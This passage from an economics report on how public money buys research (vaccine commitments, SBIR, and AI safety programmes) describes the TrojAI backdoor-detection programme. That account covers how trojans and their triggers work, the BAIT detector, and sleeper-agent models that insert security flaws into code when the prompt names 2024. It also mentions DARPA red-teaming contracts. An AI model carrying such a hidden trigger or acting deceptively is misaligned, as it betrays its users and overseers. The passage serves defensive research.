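The design did little to reward a lower price. The Serum Institute's contract for 100 million doses entitled it to $75 million in top-ups. At its price of $2, it would receive an extra $5 on each of the first 15 million doses. If it had charged $3.50, it would have received an extra $3.50 on each of the first 21 million, for the same $75 million in total. The lower price brought the top-ups in earlier. In its summary of the 2021 evaluation, Gavi calls the commitment "relatively ineffective at driving price competition".

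Kremer and colleagues, who had advised on the design, reply that the price should be judged against the lowest price at which a company will take part, not against production cost. That minimum may be much higher than the production cost, because the company has to pay for the factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. They also point out that poor countries got a large discount. By 2020 Gavi was paying $2.90 per dose, compared with at least $12 for lower-income countries in the Americas and $137 for the US government.

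Their other reply is that a price that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, because children may get no vaccine at all. They compare $3.50 with a hypothetical price of $2, and find that the lower price is better only if

**f ≤ 1.50h ÷ (0.063 − 3.55h)**

In this formula, f is the chance that manufacturers refuse to take part at $2, and h is the number of years of healthy life that a dollar could save elsewhere. The $1.50 is the saving on each dose, and the 0.063 is the number of years saved by a dose. The $3.55 is the donors' cost per dose at the lower price, including delivery and the average top-up, minus the country's contribution.

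If it costs $1,638 to save a year of healthy life by other means, f has to be below 1.5%. (The paper's main text gives 4% for this case, but the calculation in its appendix gives 1.5%.) Gavi would then be right to pay the higher price to avoid even a small risk of refusal. But the result depends heavily on what else the money could buy. If other programmes could save a year for $150, Gavi should accept a 25% risk. At $83, the cost that Kremer and colleagues cite for the pneumococcal vaccine itself, the same formula gives 89%. Gavi pays for many other vaccines, so if any of them were nearly as cost-effective and lacked funding, the case for the higher price would be weak.

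With hindsight, the designers probably set the price too high. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less, because both continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90. Every 50 cents off the price would have saved $580 million across the 1.16 billion doses. The Serum Institute's $2 price is weaker evidence about the price needed in 2009, because its vaccine was cheaper to make and the institute had received a research grant.

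The lower price has still mattered to later buyers. Lower- and middle-income countries can now buy a vaccine for $2 a dose, according to Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026), and 67% of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses in 2024.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government used a much larger budget to combine purchase orders with direct payment for research. Operation Warp Speed, its programme for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, began in May with about $10 billion and had about $18 billion by the autumn. The government supported six main vaccine candidates based on three different technologies, so that one failure would not end the programme. It also paid for factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

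The government agreed to pay Moderna up to about $955 million towards development, including large clinical trials, and in August ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no federal money for development. It accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. That order was larger than the whole pneumococcal fund, and its price of $19.50 per dose was almost three times the $7 that Gavi's suppliers received at first.

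US regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, less than a year after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. Both prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in trials. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was authorised in February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022. The other two candidates were never authorised in the US.

Pfizer's vaccine was about to enter large trials when the US government placed its order, and both successful vaccines drew on many years of earlier research, much of it publicly funded. Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, also had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government. Pfizer and Moderna could expect enormous sales, since almost every government in the world wanted a vaccine. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a large purchase order can produce early-stage research. *Advance Market Commitments and Their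 Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) compares Warp Speed with the pneumococcal commitment and concludes that such commitments are promising but need other measures to complement them.

Operation Warp Speed is better evidence about the cost of developing vaccines quickly. The US government supported several candidates at once and built manufacturing capacity that might have been useless. A buyer with $1.5 billion, the amount committed for pneumococcal vaccines, could not have done this. The benefits probably far exceeded the cost. A 2026 essay from the Center for Global Development cites an estimate that early capacity to make COVID-19 vaccines was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40.

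### The size of commitment that early research needs

CGD's essay also lists commitments and prizes that economists have designed for products that do not yet exist. Their proposed sizes vary enormously:

| Product | Proposed commitment |
|---|---|
| Sensors for safe drinking water | $12 million |
| Test for sepsis in newborn babies | $60 million |
| Vaccine to reduce methane from livestock | $700 million |
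| Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses | $3.5 billion |
| COVID-19 vaccine that protects against all variants | $4.7–6.4 billion |

These are the designers' own estimates, and no company has yet shown that it would do the research for these amounts. They are consistent with the entry condition, though. A water sensor needs only a small commitment because it is cheap to develop and test, while new drugs and vaccines need billions because clinical trials are expensive and most candidates fail. A modest budget can therefore encourage early research in a field where experiments are cheap, if the buyer can describe the result it wants.

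Few advance market commitments have followed the pneumococcal one, although a reader's comment on Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group considering one for AI safety. CGD attributes the small number to the large sums involved, the time needed to design each commitment and the shortage of institutions able to run one. Kremer and colleagues add that companies with a nearly finished product have more to gain from lobbying than those with an early idea, and that politicians may not want to work on a commitment that will produce results only after they leave office. They suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes help win support for slower ones.

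The designers of the antiviral commitment estimate that it would bring more than $1,000 in benefits for each dollar spent. They never tried to raise the money because they thought $3.5 billion was too much to ask for.

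## Research contracts for small firms in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The vaccine commitment paid nothing until a company delivered a product, so it suited large firms that could pay for research and factories themselves. Small firms often can't, but the US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) pays them in advance, with a small first award and a larger second one. Britain and the European Union have similar programmes. Economists have studied the American awards unusually carefully, so those awards are good evidence of how much a public buyer can get for a small sum.

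### How SBIR works

Roland Tibbetts of the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot in the late 1970s because small firms had little access to federal research money. Congress extended the idea across the government in 1982. By 2026 the programme and a smaller related scheme, which requires firms to work with a university or similar partner, had invested more than $81 billion in over 34,000 firms, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026).

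US law requires any agency that spends more than $100 million a year on research by outside organisations to put at least 3.2% of that budget into the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, according to *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025). The total is close to $3.5 billion a year. Officials choose the topics and the winners, but they can't spend the money outside the programme.

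An award goes through up to three phases:

1. In Phase I, a firm gets up to about $300,000 to test whether its idea is feasible.
2. In Phase II, it can get up to about $2 million to develop the idea further, usually into a prototype. Agencies normally choose from the Phase I winners.
3. In Phase III, the firm sells the result. SBIR pays nothing at this stage, so an agency that wants the product has to find the money in another budget. It may then buy from the firm without inviting competitors, and it may not show the firm's technical data to other companies.

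Firms must have fewer than 500 employees and be mostly American-owned. They don't have to contribute their own money. The government takes no shares in them and normally lets them keep the rights to their inventions.

Only some of these awards count as procurement. The Defense Department, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency use contracts mainly or exclusively, while the NSF and the National Institutes of Health rely more on grants. Myers and colleagues think the difference matters less than it appears. An agency that gives grants still chooses among proposals, and a firm that hopes for a Phase II award has good reason to stick to the project it described in Phase I.

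### The British and European versions

Britain's Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI) dates from 2001, and the government relaunched it in 2009. A public body describes a problem and invites proposals. The winners keep their intellectual property and get research contracts, typically worth up to about £100,000 for a feasibility study and up to about £1 million for a prototype. No statute requires departments to spend a fixed share of their research budgets this way, so the scheme depends on whether they choose to run competitions. Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, now calls the scheme Contracts for Innovation.

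The European Commission set out its method, pre-commercial procurement, in 2007. A public buyer hires several firms to work on the same problem. The firms first produce designs, then the best firms build prototypes, and the remaining firms test a small number of finished products. The firms own what they invent, and the buyer can use the results without paying royalties. The buyer pays the firms under contract, and the EU often gives the buyer a grant to help cover the cost.

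| Programme | Type of award | First phase | Later phases | Buying the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR | Contract or grant, depending on the agency | Up to about $300,000 | Up to about $2 million | From another budget, without competition if the agency wishes |
| SBRI | Contract | Typically up to £100,000 | Typically up to £1 million | Through ordinary purchasing |
| Pre-commercial procurement | Contract | Designs, for a sum that varies by project | Prototypes, then field tests | Through a separate purchase |

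Paying several firms protects the buyer if one approach fails, but it uses up a capped budget quickly. Suppose a buyer pays five firms €100,000 each for designs, three firms €500,000 each for prototypes and two firms €1 million each for field tests. It spends €4 million, compared with €1.6 million for backing one firm throughout. If each finalist has an independent 50% chance of success, having a second finalist raises the buyer's chance of getting a working product from 50% to 75%.

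### What happened to firms that narrowly won

The U.S. Small Business Administration (2026) lists Qualcomm, Biogen and iRobot among the companies that SBIR supported when they were young. We can't know from a list of successes what those companies would have done without an award. Comparing all the winners with all the rejected applicants doesn't isolate the effect of an award either, because officials try to pick the better firms.

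The economist Sabrina Howell found a way round this at the Energy Department. Officials ran competitions on particular topics, such as solar-powered desalination, and ranked the applicants. On average, 11 firms applied to each competition and fewer than two won. A separate office decided how many awards each competition would get, and the officials didn't know the number when they ranked the firms. Howell could therefore compare firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which were much like the winners but didn't get the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

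*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that a first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. For the Energy Department, Howell (2019) found in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* that an award of up to $150,000 raised the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250%. Winners also had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the award.

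Howell thinks that firms benefited because the award let them afford to build and test a prototype. The award might also have helped by showing investors that experts thought well of the firm, but Howell thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason. Similarly, Santoleri et al. found that firms in a European grant scheme, the SME Instrument, did better when they received money, but not when they received only an official mark of quality.

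The second award, worth up to $1 million, did much less. It doubled citation-weighted patents but had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Too few firms applied for Howell to compare those on either side of the award cutoff, so she compared winners and losers more generally. This method would overstate the award's effect if the winners were better firms to begin with, yet the results were still weak.

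Part of the explanation is that some of the most promising firms had dropped out. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her NBER summary of this research, that almost 40% of first-phase winners didn't apply for the second phase, and that those with venture capital were especially likely not to. The rules barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were majority-owned by investors.

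Howell couldn't see what firms did with the money, or link their new patents to the projects the department had paid for. Her results are strong evidence that small awards lead to more innovation, but not that they lead to the innovation the government asked for. Myers and colleagues make a related complaint about the research on SBIR, and want future evaluations to study what firms invent as well as which firms invent.

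The evidence on SBRI and pre-commercial procurement is weaker. Official reviews have relied mostly on surveys, interviews and case studies of the firms and public buyers that took part. A winner may report that a contract helped it to grow, but without a group of similar firms that narrowly lost, nobody can tell how much it would have grown anyway. Comparing these contracts with ordinary public purchases doesn't help much, because the two attract different kinds of firms. The research on the SME Instrument is better, but it can't show how well contracts work, because that scheme gave grants and had no public buyer waiting for a product.

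### Asking for less and getting more

The Air Force has tested how precisely a buyer should say what it wants. Its conventional SBIR competitions ask for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms can propose anything they think the Air Force might need. Both kinds ran at the same time and used the same scoring process.

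*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that scored above and below the award cutoff in each kind of competition. Several evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available funding set the cutoff. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award, and followed them until early 2023.

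| Outcome after the award | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | About 12 points more likely | No significant effect |
| Any new patent | 8.9 points more likely | Less likely, but the evidence is weak |
| Highly original patent | 7 points more likely | No significant effect |
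| Further SBIR awards | No effect | More likely, but the evidence is weak |

The open awards also cost less, at about $50,000 for three months of work, while the conventional ones paid $150,000 for nine. The true effects could be considerably larger or smaller than estimated, as Howell and colleagues acknowledge for the contracts, but the difference between the two kinds of award is more certain than the size of either effect.

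An obvious objection is that open competitions attracted better firms. They did attract different ones, which were smaller and more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues tested this objection in three ways:

- They adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology. The results barely changed, and the benefits weren't limited to young or small firms.
- They measured how much the proposals for each conventional topic differed from one another, as a sign of how broad the topic was. Winning an award on a broad topic led to more and better patents than winning one on a narrow topic.
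- They looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before applying to an open one. In this group, an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 points.

Given these tests, the type of firm is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it may explain some of it. On the most cautious assumptions, unobserved firm characteristics would account for about half of the difference in defence contracts and venture capital.

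The conventional awards did badly even at leading to further Air Force contracts, where they should have had an advantage. The Air Force can use a technology developed under SBIR only if it signs another contract for it, so a firm that had invented the right coating should have received one. But officials wrote the conventional topics around products they already knew about, whereas a firm in an open competition could show them a use for something they had never considered.

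The open competitions encouraged firms to adapt technology they were already developing for private customers. The Air Force got more useful products, but the competitions may have done little to change which problems the firms worked on. This suited the Air Force because it wanted new suppliers and technologies. But a buyer who wants research that private customers won't pay for may get few relevant proposals from an open call.

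Buyers can also specify the problem and leave the solution open. The Energy Department's topics in 2022 included "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies", which names a field but not a product. Howell and colleagues suggest that broad topics may be one reason the department's awards worked better than the conventional Air Force ones. The department also gave more of its awards to newcomers, which may be another reason. SBRI and pre-commercial procurement also start from a problem, and a public body could write contracts for AI safety research in the same way.

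Other agencies have adopted the open approach without waiting for more evidence. Open competitions produced 36% of SBIR awards in 2019 and 46% in 2021. In 2022, Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

### Whether public money draws in private money

A capped budget goes further if firms respond by spending more of their own money on research. Suppose that for each public dollar, firms change their own research spending by k dollars. A public budget of B then changes total research by

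**B(1 + k)**

The multiplier is 1 + k. If the government spends $10 million and k is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5 and total research spending rises by $15 million, so a small budget has a larger effect. If k is −0.4, the multiplier is 0.6 and total research spending rises by only $6 million, because firms have used some of the public money for research they would have funded themselves.

Most of the evidence comes from defence. Howell and colleagues cite studies of how defence research leads to more private research, including Frank Lichtenberg's 1988 study of federal design and technical competitions and later work by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen. They also cite a 2021 study by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca, which found that research contracts lead firms to invest more of their own money because the government may later buy the product without a competition.

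Like the vaccine companies, a firm will put more of its own money into research if it expects a profitable sale afterwards. A small award can therefore have a large effect when the agency making it also has a large purchasing budget, as does the Defense Department, which pays for about 60% of federal research and development. The same award from an agency with little money for purchases would probably have less effect.

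Studies of whole industries often express the effect in percentages, which can be misleading because the same percentages imply a smaller effect per public dollar in a field where firms do little research. Suppose the government spends $20 million on research in an industry and firms spend $80 million. If a 10% increase in public spending raises private spending by 5%, the government adds $2 million and firms add $4 million. Total spending rises by $3 for each added public dollar, a multiplier of 3. If firms had been spending only $8 million, the same percentages would give a multiplier of 1.2.

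The SBIR studies allow a rough check on the multiplier, though they don't measure it directly. One hundred open awards cost about $5 million and lead to about 12 more firms raising venture capital, or one per $417,000. If those firms raised more than that on average, the awards drew in more than a dollar for each dollar spent. However, some winners also received second-phase awards, which averaged about $830,000. If all 100 had, the cost would rise to about $7.3 million per additional firm. The multiplier could be well above or below two. Venture capital also pays for marketing and sales, so not all of it funds research.

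Cohen et al. (2026), who defend the programme, report that firms attract more than $4 of other Defense Department funding for every SBIR dollar. That funding is also public, so the ratio isn't a multiplier in the same sense. The funding also includes contracts the firms might have won without SBIR.

A multiplier measures the amount of money spent on research, but not the purpose of the research. For example, a public contract could persuade a firm to move ten engineers from making a product faster to making it more reliable. Total research would stay the same and the multiplier would be zero, even though the contract had steered the research. Conversely, an award could attract a lot of private money for work the government had no particular interest in.

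### Firms that keep winning

Some firms, which critics call "SBIR mills", win research awards year after year but sell little. At the Energy Department, 71% of applicants applied only once, but seven companies each submitted more than 50 applications. The problem seems to be worse at the Defense Department, where about three-quarters of SBIR winners in 2019 had won an award in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Energy Department.

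Cohen et al. argue that repeat awards reflect the capability a firm has built up rather than abuse. This is plausible, since good work for an agency ought to improve a firm's chance of winning again. But in the comparison of narrow winners and losers, winning a conventional Air Force award appeared to make further SBIR awards more likely without making the firm any more likely to sell to the military or obtain a patent. A firm whose capabilities had grown should have done better on those outcomes too, which suggests that something other than capability led to the repeat awards.

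Repeat winners also benefit less from each new award. In the Energy Department data, the effect on patents fell by about 20% for each award a firm had already won. If the decline compounds, a firm with three earlier awards gets about half the benefit that a newcomer gets. Howell concludes that awards to larger, frequent winners seem to replace private investment, which means a multiplier below one. So the same budget would probably produce more research if agencies gave more of it to new firms.

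The open competitions haven't shown this pattern. Nearly all firms that applied to them in 2020 had won no Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of conventional applicants in 2019. But this may be only because the open competitions were then two years old, and a firm needs longer than that to become a habitual winner.

### No buyer after the research

A firm can complete both research phases successfully and still find no buyer for the result, much as contractors did in the Defense Department's chip programme of the 1980s. This is likely under SBIR because the office that pays for the research usually isn't the one that would use the product. The office that would use it has its own budget and plans, and may never have asked for the research.

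When an agency funds research but doesn't buy the result, the effect on the firm depends on whether it has other customers. The Energy Department doesn't buy the technologies that its SBIR awards produce, but the awards increased firms' revenue because they could sell energy equipment to private companies. The maker of a specialised aircraft part may have no other customer. Research that protects the public without helping the user may also lack other buyers, so an agency that pays for it may have to commit money to buying the result or require others to use it.

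In individual cases, a small award has preceded a large purchase. The defence company Anduril won its first federal contract through an open Air Force competition in 2019, and had at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. But it already had venture capital and might have won defence work without the competition. Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract two months later. The research was almost certainly unfinished by then, so the award may have helped mainly by introducing the firm to a buyer, if it helped at all.

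### The 2026 law

SBIR is authorised until 30 September 2031. Its previous authorisation expired on 30 September 2025, and agencies could make no new awards for more than six months while Congress argued about reforms, according to Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). President Trump signed the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) on 13 April 2026. The law lets agencies carry unspent SBIR money from fiscal year 2026 into the following year. Even so, a small firm waiting for its next award may not have been able to keep its researchers through the lapse.

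To deal with repeat winners, the law requires each agency to limit how many proposals a firm may submit, starting in fiscal year 2027. The limit must be the same for every firm, and agencies can waive it for up to 5% of their topics. This should reduce mass applications, but it doesn't require agencies to favour newcomers or consider whether a firm has ever sold anything.

The law also creates much larger Phase II awards, of up to $30 million over four years, at agencies that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR. To qualify, a firm must have received at least one earlier Phase II award and must match the new money in full. At the Defense Department, a senior purchasing official must also have committed to include the technology in the department's budget plans, and at least a fifth of the matching money must come from other new defence funding.

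Howell found that small first awards to new firms did the most good and larger second awards did little, which gives some reason to doubt the new defence awards. But the second awards she studied didn't require a buyer, and the defence awards do. The matching rule is less reassuring than it looks, because the match can come entirely from other government programmes. The law says any private money must be "new", but an agency will find it hard to tell whether investors would have provided it anyway.

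Other provisions try to connect researchers with buyers. Purchasing officials will get training on Phase III contracts, and the Defense Department must give small firms direct access to the offices that might buy their technology. The law also requires officials to report whether later contracts use technology that SBIR paid for, and to link follow-on contracts to the original award. Howell and colleagues could link later contracts only to a firm, so these records should help show whether the government eventually bought the technology it had paid to develop.

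## Public programmes that pay for AI safety research

Public programmes for AI safety research are much smaller than the American small-firm programme, which spends about $3.5 billion a year. Most are worth tens of millions of dollars over several years, and no economist seems to have studied them as carefully as Howell studied the small firms. Two American research agencies have bought such work under contract, and one has also run a large prize competition. In Britain, two public bodies have mostly given grants.

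### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has secretly trained into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a certain trigger. For example, a system that recognises road signs might read every stop sign correctly except those with a particular sticker. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem because the tests won't include the sticker. Governments have reason to worry about this, since they often use models that someone else trained.

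The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find ways of detecting trojans in AI systems. Its partner, the Army Research Office, planned a joint two-year effort by several research groups. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 and added research on removing trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the research teams as contracted, so TrojAI counts as procurement. IARPA does not appear to have published the total cost.

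The teams competed in a series of test rounds, each of which worked like this:

1. Testers led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, prepared a set of models and put trojans in about half of them.
2. NIST published some of the models and said which had trojans, so that the teams could develop detectors.
3. Each team sent NIST its detector as a software package. NIST ran it without an internet connection on models that the team had never seen.
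4. The detector gave each model a probability of containing a trojan. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which researchers outside the programme could also enter.
5. NIST kept a third set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second set by submitting again and again.

The testers built 19,264 models for these rounds, from very small networks to language models with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They made later rounds harder by publishing fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one with a trojan.

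NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 6.9 for 0.999. A detector that was nearly always right could therefore score badly because of one overconfident error, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. NIST later switched its main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

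### How well the detectors worked

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach. The best results they list for it in selected rounds are:

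| Type of model | Round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
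| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The scores barely rise until 2023, but they understate some progress because the testers kept changing the task. In the 2022 round on finding objects in images, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while several existing detectors needed about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University developed a detector that took a few hundred seconds. This is good evidence that TrojAI steered research, since the team was solving a problem the buyer had set.

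Success in one round often did not carry over to the next. Some detectors did well on one set of image classifiers but poorly on another, and moving from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work. Many detectors were also sensitive to details such as how quickly the tester had trained the model. False alarms were common because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look like trojans. Reese and colleagues think some of the same methods could also find these ordinary flaws, which would make the methods useful even for models nobody has tampered with.

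The testers also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, so IARPA got some benefit from paying several groups to work on the same problem.

### From small models to large language models

TrojAI could not begin work on large language models until Meta released the parameters of its first Llama models in February 2023. TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12 models for teams to learn from and 12 for the test, and four teams got a perfect AUC.

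Trigger inversion is hard to do on language models because there are so many possible phrases to try. The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, searches for the hidden response instead. It takes ordinary prompts, adds one word or word fragment as the start of an answer, and checks what the model generates next. If someone has trained the model to give a particular sentence, its first word tends to bring out the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every possible first word and flags the model if one leads to an answer to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability.

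A perfect score on 12 models was unlikely to be luck. If half of them had trojans, a detector that ranked the models at random would separate the two groups only once in 924 attempts, on average. But the trojans were all similar, each with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. When the testers ran the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This weakness matters because an unreliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model.

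BAIT is also poorly suited to trojans that have no fixed response. Reese and colleagues describe research on language models trained as "sleeper agents". These models behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call today's large models an unsolved security challenge.

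Removing a trojan proved harder than detecting one. NIST scored repairs by a measure it called fidelity:

**fidelity = (a₀ − a₁) ÷ a₀ × (q₁ ÷ q₀)**

Here a is how often the trigger works and q is the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, with the subscripts 0 and 1 marking values before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The best repairs of image classifiers scored above 0.9.

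For language models, the best score on the leaderboard in late December 2024 was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after that entry's repair. NIST's example code, a template for submissions, scored 0.45. Another team reduced the triggers' success rate to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing.

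### Whether TrojAI changed the field

TrojAI changed what its own teams worked on, but its effect on other researchers is less certain. NIST published much of the data, and the programme manager told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that Britain's Alan Turing Institute had used it to develop a kind of firewall for AI models without being part of the programme. That is only one example of TrojAI influencing outside work, and Reese and colleagues, who ran or took part in the programme, concede that they had hoped to involve more outside researchers.

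Research on trojans was growing independently of TrojAI. Other researchers had described the basic attack and an early form of trigger inversion before the programme started, and many later advances came from outside it. TrojAI's most distinctive contribution was probably its thousands of test models. A university group would have struggled to build so many, and a company would have had little reason to give them away.

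### Attacking military AI on purpose

The Defense Department's DARPA has run several programmes on the weaknesses of AI systems. GARD worked on defences against inputs designed to fool a model. AIQ looks for mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. The newest is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness).

SABER pays for a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out how an enemy might do it. DARPA explains that researchers have mostly tried such attacks in simulations or tidy physical tests, so nobody knows how well they would work against military equipment in the field. The contracts are small:

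- BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).
- Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million on the same day, according to a contract notice on BidPulsar.
- Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million in May.

The government reimburses BAE's costs under its contract, so the government bears the risk if the research fails. All three contracts are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them. A public buyer can be almost the only customer for research like SABER's, since few private customers need to know whether an enemy can fool the AI in a military vehicle.

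### A prize for finding and fixing software flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used AI to secure other software and did not study the safety of AI, but it shows what a public prize can achieve when the organisers can measure success. They planted flaws in real open-source programs, and teams built systems that had to find and patch them without human help. The prizes totalled $29.5 million (DARPA, 2024). Of this, $8.5 million was for the final in August 2025, including a first prize of $4 million (DARPA, 2025).

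| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA says the teams in the final found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, which fits the 63 challenges reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides shown at the prize ceremony, lists 70 planted flaws, which lowers the shares to 77% and 61%. The teams also supplied patches for 11 of the real flaws.

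DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per successful task. It covers only the $359,000 spent on computing and language models during the final, and it counts a flaw once for each team that found it. Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 different planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw, including patching. The prizes for the final add another $157,000 per flaw, and the teams had spent two years developing their systems.

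A later bonus round was much cheaper. DARPA offered the seven finalists $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is at most about $17,000 per flaw.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement between the semifinal and the final came from the prize. The commercial language models the teams relied on were improving quickly, so the teams would probably have done better in 2025 even with their old designs. The tasks also changed between rounds. *SoK* (2026), a detailed study of the competition, does credit the teams with technical advances, but also identifies limitations they had not overcome.

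Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the teams competing for the prize more than $1 million in credits for using their models, according to Axios. DARPA made finalists agree to release their systems, so others could use the results without paying for the research again.

### Why ARIA cancelled its largest grant

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aimed to develop a way to build AI systems for particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, with numerical guarantees about their safety. ARIA said in its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* that it would give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single organisation for the machine learning research.

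ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the application deadline of 1 October 2025, having already paid a handful of teams to write full proposals. The programme's director said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that he had come to think it more likely than not that nobody would win. AI companies were improving their models so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities ARIA wanted to pay for to "come online soon by default". He based this partly on measurements by the research group METR of how long a task AI systems can complete.

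This is the clearest example in any of these programmes of a public funder asking, before it spent the money, whether the work would happen without it. If the director was right, the £18 million would have bought something that companies were about to develop for their other customers. In its revised plan for the programme, ARIA supports his view with a newer example, a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software. The job would have taken a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks.

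But the decision rests on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and a model that can write the necessary software may not be used to make safety guarantees. Somebody still has to decide what counts as safe for an electricity grid and persuade its operator to rely on the result. The revised programme focuses on getting organisations to adopt such systems, with supply chains and clinical trials as other possible uses. It is still unclear whether the programme will deliver guarantees that those organisations trust.

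ARIA's change of direction also shows an advantage of a small, flexible budget. An agency legally required to spend a fixed amount on the topic, as under the American small-firm programme, would have found it harder to stop.

### The Alignment Project and its private backers

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants a choice of two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design systems that don't try. Both are close to the centre of AI safety research.

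The institute launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, so the average grant was about £450,000, with a maximum of £1 million. Successful applicants could also get computing time from a pool of up to £5 million in credits, according to DIGIT.

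The AI Security Institute also runs a scheme for protecting infrastructure and public services from the effects of AI. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

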